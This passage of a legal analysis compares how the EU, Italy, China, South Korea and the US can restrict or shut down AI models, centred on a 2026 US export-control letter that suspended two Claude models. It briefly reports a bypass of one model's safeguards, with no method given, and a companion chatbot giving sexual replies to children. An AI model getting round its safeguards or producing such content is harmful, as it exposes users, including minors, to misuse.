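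The Commission cannot turn a model off itself, so it depends on the provider to carry out the request. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. Article 101, which creates these fines, mentions periodic penalties in its rules for setting the amount but does not expressly create them. The Commission's power to impose daily penalties is therefore clearer for a chatbot than for the model inside it.

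In urgent cases, the procedural rules allow the Commission to order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that the provider appears to have broken the Act. The order may keep the model off the market. The rules set neither a maximum duration nor a review date. By contrast, EU competition law and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, require interim measures to last for a specified period, which the Commission can renew if necessary. The same requirement here would have placed little burden on the Commission.

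A provider might also challenge the rule itself. The AI Act allowed the Commission to make detailed rules for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines, and a power to take a model off the market is difficult to describe as a safeguard for the provider. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict models, so the new rule only settles what happens in an emergency. But Article 93 refers to requests and the procedural rules refer to orders, which weakens that reply.

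None of these measures would stop copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Hearings, reasons and appeals

In both procedures, Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020 requires the authority to send its decision to the company without delay, state the exact grounds, and explain how and by when the company can challenge it. Before deciding, the authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. If the company then gets the maximum of 15 working days to correct the fault, the call centre's software could stay in full use for five weeks after the authority first proposed an order.

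The authority may act before hearing the company if health, safety or another public interest protected by the relevant law makes the matter too urgent to wait. It must then hear the company as soon as possible and "promptly" review the measure, though Article 18 sets no number of days. The American device rules are stricter on timing, ordinarily requiring a hearing within ten working days of a stop order.

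Providers of general-purpose models have stronger rights when the Commission proposes a fine. They get at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages, and can then see its file. The draft rules allowed only 14 days, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. But if the Commission restricts a model without proposing a fine, the provider can rely only on Article 18, although losing the European market may cost it much more than a fine.

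A company can challenge a national authority's order in that country's courts. It can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's General Court, normally within two months, and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. A request under Article 93 probably counts as a decision for this purpose, since ignoring it can lead to a fine. Going to court does not suspend the measure. The company can ask the court's president to suspend it, but must show a plausible case and a threat of serious and irreparable harm, and the EU courts seldom treat lost income as irreparable.

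EU judges may cancel, reduce or increase a fine, but they can only annul a recall decision or leave it in place. If they gave the Commission the wide discretion that the Council had in *Fedesa*, they would annul a recall only for an obvious mistake or a serious procedural fault.

A hospital that uses the model is in a weaker position than the provider. To sue in Luxembourg, it would have to show that a decision addressed to the provider concerned it "directly and individually", a test that customers rarely meet. The rules also give customers more opportunity to be heard when they want an intervention than when one would harm them. A company that builds its own product on a model may complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the Act. If its complaint led to proceedings, it may also comment before the Commission closes them. It has no corresponding right to comment before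 the Commission restricts the model.

### What applies since 2 August 2026?

The EU has brought the Act into force in stages, and the Omnibus delayed some of them.

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as emotion recognition at work |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for newly released general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The enforcement procedures, fines for model providers and most transparency duties |
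| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, postponed from August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, postponed from August 2027 |

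Authorities received their powers before most of the rules they are meant to enforce took effect. Until December 2027, a national authority can't find that hiring software breaks the requirements for high-risk systems, because those requirements don't yet apply. Even after that, software already on the market generally remains exempt unless its design changes significantly. The delay also limits Article 82, which covers only high-risk systems, because the Omnibus postponed the rules that define them. For now, authorities have the firmest grounds to act against prohibited practices, transparency breaches that create a risk, and general-purpose models released since August 2025.

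By early October 2026, neither the Commission nor any national authority had announced a restriction, withdrawal or recall under these procedures. The procedures were only two months old, and no court had ruled on them.

### Italy's orders against Replika, ChatGPT and DeepSeek

European regulators have already used EU privacy law to stop chatbots. Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a data-protection authority impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban" on the processing of personal data. A chatbot has to process whatever its users type, so such a ban can stop it as completely as a shutdown. Italy's authority, the Garante, has used this power three times against well-known chatbots.

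In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. Replika had no real age check, and journalists had shown that it gave sexual answers to people who said they were children. The Garante also reasoned that Luka couldn't rely on a contract as its legal basis for processing children's data, because children can't validly make one. Luka had 20 days to report what it had done to comply. In June the Garante suspended the order on conditions that included age checks and a clearer privacy notice. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million and found that the age checks were still inadequate.

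On 30 March 2023 the Garante's president, acting alone under an urgency rule, issued a similar order against ChatGPT. Ten days earlier a software fault had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations. The stated grounds were that OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy the next day and refunded recent subscribers.

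On 11 April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to publish a fuller notice, let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask users to confirm their age. It had until the end of April to do most of this and until the end of September to introduce a proper age-verification system. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after four weeks.

The court proceedings came later and concerned a fine. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, which OpenAI said was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. By then ChatGPT had been back in Italy for almost three years, so the ruling came too late to help users who had lost access in April 2023.

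The third order, in January 2025, was the fastest. The Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek what data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. Two days after asking, the Garante ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores. The order concerned only what the two companies did with people's data, so it didn't affect downloaded copies of the model.

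| | Replika | ChatGPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | Total | Total | Total for the companies' own service |
| Scope | Users in Italy | People in Italy | People in Italy |
| Duration | Nearly five months | Four weeks | No end date |
| Conditions for return | Age checks, clearer notice | Published list with separate deadlines | None published with the order |

All three orders were limited in territory but otherwise severe. The ChatGPT order is the hardest to defend as necessary. The GDPR also lets an authority set a company a deadline to comply while its service continues. The Garante let ChatGPT return five months before the deadline for proper age verification, so it evidently didn't think the lack of such verification required a total block. On the other hand, OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, and it took only weeks to meet demands that might otherwise have taken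 months. If the Garante could reasonably expect OpenAI to ignore a milder order, that order would not have been equally effective, and the block would pass the necessity test.

The Replika order has a firmer basis because the alleged harm was happening in the conversations themselves. But an order covering only users whose age Luka had not verified would have addressed the danger to children without cutting off verified adults, some of whom were deeply attached to their companions. It would not have protected emotionally fragile adults, whom the Garante was also worried about. A milder order against DeepSeek was unlikely to work, because the companies denied that the Garante had authority over them.

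The block on ChatGPT appears to have disrupted work only briefly. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used records from the code-hosting site GitHub to compare software developers in Italy with those in other European countries. They found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. Use of tools that get round such blocks rose at the same time, so output may have recovered because people could easily evade the order rather than because they had little need for ChatGPT.

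If Italy's data protection authority acted alone against OpenAI today, Article 66 of the GDPR would limit its order to three months. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads the case, and other authorities may act alone only in exceptional and urgent circumstances. The limit didn't apply in 2023, but OpenAI has since made its Irish company responsible for European users' data. The Commission's AI rules have no similar time limit for urgent measures.

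### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have applied since August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, enforces them together with other ministries. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem by means such as retraining the model, and report the matter to the authorities. An earlier draft gave providers three months to retrain a model to stop it producing the same content again. The final text dropped this deadline, which was sensible given how unreliable such retraining is.

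If a provider breaks the measures, the authorities first apply the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, they can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly and order it to correct the fault by a deadline. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. The measures set no maximum length for a suspension or test for ending it. For services offered from abroad, the CAC can have other bodies block access.

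The same measures require providers to offer a "safe, stable and continuous" service, a duty to users that the AI Act does not impose on chatbot providers. It is unclear from the measures how users could enforce this duty or whether it would limit a suspension that the authorities order.

In July 2026 China added rules for human-like services, such as AI companions, which imitate a personality and form emotional ties with users. The CAC's December 2025 draft required providers to remind users after two hours of continuous use that they were talking to a machine, and to bring in a human when somebody threatened suicide. It let officials summon a provider to a meeting and demand changes. Penalties rose, as in 2023, from a warning to an order for correction and then a suspension. The draft also required providers to handle the removal of a function properly, for instance by announcing it in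 advance.

Neither set of rules has a detailed procedure for appeals, so China's general administrative law applies. Before imposing a penalty, officials must tell the company the facts, reasons and legal basis and listen to its reply. The company can demand a formal hearing if the penalty would close down its business activity, as an order to suspend a service probably would. An order to correct a fault doesn't usually count as a penalty, so the company may have no right to a hearing even if it has to retrain its model.

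The company can ask for an administrative review within 60 days or sue, normally within six months. Neither step usually suspends the order. Chinese courts can annul a penalty that is "obviously inappropriate", which in principle allows some review of proportionality. However, technology companies rarely sue the CAC.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, gives the science minister much narrower powers. The minister may investigate suspected breaches of certain duties, such as labelling AI-generated content, managing the risks of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and protecting people affected by "high-impact" systems. If the investigation confirms a breach, the minister may order the company to stop or correct it.

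Such an order requires the company to correct or stop the breach. If an image generator fails to label realistic fake videos, the minister can tell the company to label them or stop producing them. The Act gives the minister no express power to recall the generator or switch off its other functions. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large foreign provider could easily afford that fine. The Korean order is therefore easier to defend as proportionate than a European recall, but it may achieve very little against a company that refuses to cooperate.

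Korea's general administrative laws also protect companies. Officials must normally give notice of a proposed order, let the company comment, and give reasons for their decision, though they can skip the notice when public safety urgently requires it. The General Act on Public Administration expressly requires every official measure to be proportionate. A company generally has 90 days to appeal to an administrative tribunal or a court, and either can suspend the order if waiting for a ruling would cause serious harm.

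| Power | Notice before the measure | Reasons | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | At least ten working days, except in urgent cases | Exact grounds | National courts or the EU courts |
| GDPR in Italy | A hearing in principle, but none before the urgent ChatGPT order | Required | Ordinary courts |
| Chinese AI rules | Notice and a chance to reply before a penalty | Facts, reasons and legal basis | Administrative review or a court |
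| South Korean AI Basic Act | Notice and a chance to comment, except in urgent cases | Required | Administrative tribunal or a court |

South Korea's privacy regulator treated DeepSeek more mildly than Italy's did. In February 2025, at the regulator's recommendation, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea. The website stayed open and people who already had the app could keep using it, but their data continued to go to DeepSeek while the regulator was still investigating where it went. The regulator then found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without proper consent, and recommended corrections. Downloads resumed at the end of April, after about ten weeks.

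## What happened when the US ordered access to two Claude models cut off?

American law has no counterpart to the recall powers in the EU AI Act. When US officials wanted to stop two Claude models in June 2026, they used export-control law, which normally governs the sale of American chips, machinery and software to foreign buyers. They barred foreign nationals from accessing the models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful.

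### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse, and anyone could use it. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners who defend computer systems. A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them.

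At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, the letter said that "until further notice" Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located". That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic disabled both models that night, while its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

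Officials feared there was a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carries Reuters' reporting. Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily. Over the first weekend, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

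Lutnick eased the order in two further letters.

| Letter | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for every foreign person | Licence needed for every foreign person | "Until further notice" |
| 26 June | No change | No licence needed for listed organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's foreign employees | Lutnick could change the list at any time |
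| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed | Commerce could reimpose the controls |

The letter of 30 June came with conditions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that the controls could return if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic's own list of commitments is more detailed. It includes early access for government testers to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious misuse, staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common voluntary industry standard.

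Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter aimed at the reported bypass. As of 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to other partners, but it was still working with the government on which of them would get it.

### Had anyone asked Anthropic to fix the model first?

David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's position. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials the bypass. Officials then asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Sacks said that the company refused, putting its consumer product ahead of safety, and that the export control was a reluctant last resort.

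In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company considered the bypass narrow and said it gave users nothing they couldn't already get from other public models. It argued that no developer could release anything new if regulators everywhere withdrew models for faults like this. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

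Neither Anthropic's statement nor its later post mentions a request to fix or withdraw the model. If Sacks is right, Anthropic had notice and Commerce escalated only after a milder step had failed. If the request never came, or came an hour before the letter, Commerce went straight to its most severe option. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent on 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked when officials had first raised their concerns, whether they had asked for a voluntary pause or repair, and how much time passed before the formal order.

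Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), testified to a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order rested on an "evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, though he would not confirm or deny that such a call had taken place. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a technical centre elsewhere in the department, carries out such assessments. The government has not published this one. Anthropic reports that researchers from the same centre tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards could still have one dangerous gap, but only the assessment itself would show how dangerous officials thought the gap was.

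Some observers suspected a different motive. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* noted that it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic among American AI companies. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the order. But the government didn't invent the concern, since the warning came from Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic and earns money from hosting its models.

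### The powers behind the letter

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Most of its controls are public lists of goods and destinations. In an *"is informed" letter*, BIS instead privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, and the requirement applies as soon as the company has the letter. Kessler testified that such a letter doesn't need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

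According to Just Security, the US regularly uses these letters to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually naming particular buyers that may be involved in weapons programmes, and often as a first step towards public rules. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) mentions letters to the chip maker Nvidia as recently as 2025. The Anthropic letter was unusually broad because it named no suspect buyer and covered almost everyone in the world who isn't American.

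Lutnick relied on two provisions, and neither is a good fit for an order that broad. Section 744.22 of the regulations restricts exports for military-intelligence purposes in a short list of countries, including Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports because there is an unacceptable risk of *diversion*, meaning that the item will end up with one of those countries' intelligence services. On its face, this gives no reason to stop a dentist in Lyon from using Fable 5. Commerce's best reply is that anyone can reach a hosted model from anywhere, so a Chinese agency could easily evade a licence requirement limited to the listed countries by opening an account through a front company in France. But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide control on almost anything sold online, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department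 Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a requirement of this reach on these grounds "without precedent".

The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, deals with emerging technologies essential to national security. The text, as LegalFix reproduces it, lets the Secretary impose interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which is exactly what an "is informed" letter does. However, the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Subsection (a), in the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, sets up an identification process that several departments run together and that must include a public comment period.

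The four House members asked whether Commerce had gone through that process before it treated the two models as an emerging technology. Kessler's testimony doesn't settle this, because he explained why other departments need not sign off on a letter, but the statute also requires them to take part earlier, when the government identifies emerging technologies. Commerce could answer that an interim control would be useless if months of public comment had to come first. That is a sensible policy argument, but the section's wording favours the House members, because it allows interim controls on technologies that the government has already identified. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, so no earlier practice or judgment supports either reading.

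### Does answering a prompt export a model?

Even a valid licence requirement applies only to exports. The regulations define an export mainly as sending an item out of the United States. They also cover *deemed exports*, in which somebody in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. An engineer in Texas who shows secret chip designs to a French colleague has, in law, exported them to France. Whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a question from Lyon depends on what the exported thing would be, and there are three candidates.

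Rozenshtein finds the *weights* the easiest to classify, since they are the technology itself and anyone who holds them can run the model. But they stay on the provider's servers when a user sends a prompt, so a control on them would affect few people besides the foreign Anthropic employees who work with them directly. Rozenshtein points out that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the fault that worried the government. The letter of 26 June removed that obstacle two weeks later.

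The models' answers do reach the user. The Export Control Reform Act defines technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, so an answer explaining how to manufacture a controlled radar part might count, while a recipe would not. A control on answers would therefore have to specify which controlled items it was meant to protect, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter named none. Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, including their harmless answers.

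That leaves *access* to the running model, which is what the letter restricted in practice. BIS had long held that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives neither the software nor its source code. It said so in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies rely on and which were still on its website in June 2026. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 BIS rule, under which theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because nothing has been revealed. A person who chats with Fable 5 does not see its weights, design or source code.

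Commerce's most promising counter-argument concerns *distillation*, which means sending a model an enormous number of questions and using the answers to train a copy with similar abilities. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Commerce might argue that if enough answers can reproduce the model, selling answers amounts to releasing the technology slowly. In reply, the Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary programs. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from the version of a program that a computer runs to the source code that a human wrote, yet the regulations exclude the version the computer runs from the deemed-export rule. The comparison is persuasive for ordinary users, who send a few dozen questions a day, but weaker for a laboratory that sends millions. A limit on bulk use would deal with that laboratory without cutting off ordinary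 users.

Congress seems to have shared the older view of remote access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of restricted technology. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote his letters. A court might infer from the bill that BIS doesn't yet have this power, though courts are cautious about drawing conclusions from bills that haven't become law.

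Commerce also had a more orderly option. Mayer Brown suggests that it could publish a rule placing models with particular technical features in 0Y521, a holding category for new items. The rule would apply to every developer, and the classification would lapse after a year unless the government extended it or moved the item to a permanent category. The rule would not solve the problem of remote access, but companies would know what had triggered the control and when it was due to end.

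### Why the courts could do little

An American who thinks an agency has acted unreasonably normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act. In one such case, the Supreme Court faulted a regulator for dropping airbags without considering them. But section 4821(a) of title 50 exempts everything the Commerce Department does under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on public comment and judicial review, so this kind of suit is not available.

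The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), which concerned computer files for printing guns. In 2020 control over these files moved from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued, fearing that the change would let the files spread. A trial judge blocked the State Department's rule, partly because he thought Commerce had added a new provision without proper notice. The appeals court reversed him, two to one. It held that the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act bars more than one kind of complaint. Nobody can sue the federal government without its consent, which the Act supplies for most challenges to agencies. Where the Act doesn't apply, there is no consent, and Commerce's decisions become "in effect, judicially unreviewable".

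The dissenting judge would have kept the block, mainly because he thought courts could review the State Department's decision. As the majority describes his view, the bar protecting Commerce was irrelevant because the trial judge had blocked only the State Department's rule. The opinion therefore does little to help a customer challenge a Commerce letter. Courts could not set aside a Commerce order as arbitrary, even if it removed a model from everyone when a rollback would have been enough.

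A person can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, for instance its rules on due process, speech or compensation, or that officials acted *ultra vires*, meaning wholly outside the powers Congress gave them. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), the federal appeals court in Washington heard an *ultra vires* claim under an earlier export statute with a similar exemption. But in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court held that such a claim succeeds only if the agency went entirely beyond its powers and against a specific prohibition in a statute. The main objections to the Anthropic letter probably don't meet that test. BIS's view that remote access isn't an export comes from its own opinions and rules, and the statute does not expressly forbid it to change that view. The missing identification process is a better basis for a claim, though a court might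 see it as a failure to follow a requirement rather than a breach of a prohibition.

A provider could also defy the order and raise these arguments in its defence when Commerce tried to punish it. Few would take that risk, because the Act allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations and civil fines even for unintentional ones. Commerce's rules also permit an internal appeal to the Under Secretary. In June 2026 that would have meant asking Kessler to overrule his own superior, and the order would have stayed in force during the appeal unless he agreed to suspend it.

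### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic did not sue over the letter. It was negotiating for the return of its most valuable products, and said it was grateful to the administration for its cooperation. The challenge came from Legion LegalTech, a customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion built its platform on Anthropic's models and that some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June, Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said it would seek a temporary block while the case went on. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a small company that falls behind for a few weeks may never catch up.

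Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. It also claimed that the models and their answers were "informational materials", a category that includes books, films and news and that Congress protects from economic sanctions. But according to the Harvard essay, this protection belongs to the sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and export-control law has no exact equivalent. The export regulations do exempt software that its maker has already published. That exemption probably wouldn't have helped, because Anthropic had given the public access to Fable 5 but kept the model itself on its servers.

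Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed its complaint, and Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. If Legion had continued, Commerce would have asked the judge to dismiss the case as moot, because federal courts decide only live disputes. Legion could have answered that Lutnick had expressly kept the power to reimpose the controls. Courts sometimes hear a case on that ground, but Legion had little reason to pay for the argument once it had its tools back. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can switch off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No one outside the government can know whether the agency acted "without evidence", because officials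 say they made an assessment but have not released it.

The restrictions lasted eighteen days. A federal court can issue an emergency order in less time than that, but it can rarely reach a considered judgment on a new question of export law. A government can therefore impose such restrictions repeatedly, lifting them within a month each time, without any court deciding whether it has the power to impose them.

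### From foreign nationals to everyone

The regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is not an American citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected refugee, so a Canadian with a green card may use a controlled item but a Canadian on a work visa may not. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where somebody is connecting from, and a payment card shows which bank issued it, but neither shows a person's citizenship or immigration status.

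Suppose, using invented figures, that a provider has ten million users in the United States and that 4% of them, or 400,000, are foreign persons. If the provider asks every user for identity documents and catches 99% of the foreign persons, it still lets 4,000 through. The statute's basic maximum civil fine is $300,000 per violation. If Commerce counted each of those people as one violation, the provider could face up to $1.2 billion in fines. The provider would lose revenue if it shut everyone out, but it would avoid this risk.

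Business customers make the task harder still. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many people use a model without logging in to it. A sales platform or coding tool may pass on their requests automatically, so the provider sees only the business customer's account. To comply, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of its customers' employees, and sometimes of its customers' customers. The law firm advised companies to find every tool that might call the two models and check whether it would switch to another model without notice if the call failed.

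The order took effect immediately, leaving no time for even an imperfect check. If Lutnick had allowed two weeks, Anthropic might have kept access open for some verified American organisations. The letter of 26 June is evidence for this, because it restored Mythos 5 by naming approved organisations and letting all their staff use it, whatever their nationality. Lutnick could have attached such a list to his first letter, since Anthropic had chosen the Mythos 5 partners and already knew who they were.

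### Was the order proportionate?

In *intensity*, the order was as severe as an intervention can be short of deletion, because it cut off every use of the two models although the concern was about one kind of misuse. Its *scope* was all foreign nationals on paper but all users in practice, a group Anthropic put in the hundreds of millions. Its *duration* was open-ended, with no review date and no published condition for ending it. According to Fortune (2026), officials told Anthropic during the talks that the limits would be lifted once the security concerns had been addressed, but an outsider could not have said what that would require.

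The case for starting with a severe measure is reasonable. Loveless, an export lawyer, writes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that officials stop the export first and argue about the technical merits later. If the bypass had given a hostile intelligence service a powerful new weapon, a few days of delay could have done permanent damage. If Anthropic had already refused to act, a second request would not have been as effective as the order, so it wouldn't count as a milder alternative under the necessity step. Commerce also eased the measure in stages as the talks progressed, as an authority should after acting quickly.

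The order is much harder to justify for Mythos 5. The reported fault was a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards, and its users were vetted partners whom Anthropic allowed to do defensive security work that Fable 5 blocks, so a bypass in Fable 5 gave them nothing new. Officials may have had a separate worry, such as foreign partners passing on their access, but they didn't disclose one. The order took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to find and repair weaknesses in important systems. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that allied countries' cyber defences suffered from the loss.

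For Fable 5, the outcome depends on facts the government has not released. Anthropic says its tests found the same abilities in every other model it tried, including several older and weaker ones. If that is right, the order did little to reduce the danger, because an attacker could use another model. The measure would then come close to failing the suitability step as well. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government could have rebutted it by publishing a comparison, at least in summary, as the House members asked.

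The dispute ended after Anthropic trained a filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. A filter is far milder than a shutdown, but Anthropic needed time to train it. The order would therefore have been easiest to justify as a short suspension of Fable 5 alone, with a date by which Commerce would test the filter and decide whether to lift the suspension. Under the FDA's rules, a manufacturer can ordinarily get a hearing within ten working days. Anthropic got partial relief about as quickly, after two weeks, but through private talks in which it had to accept whatever standard officials applied.

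Those talks also produced commitments that went well beyond the filter that repairs Fable 5. One was early government access to future models, which does not fix the fault, whatever its merits as policy. Lutnick's public explanation was similarly broad. Fortune (2026) reports that he wrote that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable 5 had "alignment" with American interests. An authority that can demand unrelated promises in return for lifting an emergency measure has a reason to keep the measure in place after the emergency has passed. Italy's data protection authority had at least published its conditions before ChatGPT returned.

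At the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Kessler told Congress that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary procedure in the executive order. HSF Kramer asks how voluntary that procedure can be after the Anthropic letter. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that private letters to single companies were replacing transparent rules that apply equally to all. Keith Self, a Republican member, also questioned the agency's approach. Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation meant more national security.

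### Europe's dependence on an American provider

The order cut off users in countries the United States counts as close allies. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to the two systems while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web. This stopped some of the independent testing that could have shown how serious the fault was.

Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch" and said it strengthened the case for the EU to secure its own AI, Sobhan reports. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, found that the withdrawal had renewed other countries' efforts to rely less on American AI, according to MeriTalk's summary of its 31 July report. The report also said that some analysts thought the decision to lift the controls lacked transparency.

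European law gave these users very little protection. Under Anthropic's European terms, the company does not have to give the usual 30 days' notice when it has to obey the law, so a customer could at most leave and recover part of the fee. The EU's "blocking statute" forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions, but it covers only American measures against Cuba and Iran, not the export-control law. It also could not have forced an American company to keep serving Europeans at the risk of prosecution at home.

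Running the models in European data centres would not have helped either, because the letter covered every destination and bound the company that controlled the models. A hospital in Lyon would have been protected from the cutoff only if it used a model that Anthropic did not control, such as one from a European provider or an open-weight model on the hospital's own machines. Either might be less capable than Fable 5, and a European regulator with a good reason to stop an open-weight model would also be unable to do so.

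The European Commission has a comparable power under the AI Act, but its reach is narrower. It can have a general-purpose model withdrawn from the EU market, but the provider can keep serving Americans. After Lutnick's letter to one company in California, Europeans, Canadians and Americans all lost access to both Claude models at once.

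## What constitutional limits would an American shutdown order meet?

Export-control orders must comply with the Constitution, even though Congress has exempted them from most court review. A provider facing a federal shutdown order could claim that the government denied it a fair hearing, restricted speech, punished it for criticism or took its property without paying. These claims matter most when the provider has no other way to challenge the order in court. Donohue (2026) explains in *The National Security Administrative State* that judges can't review the President's own decisions for unreasonableness under the Administrative Procedure Act, but can still decide whether they are constitutional. The Supreme Court did so in 1952, when it ended President Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War.

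The Constitution restricts governments, not companies, so users have no constitutional claim when a provider retires a model on its own initiative.

### Due process

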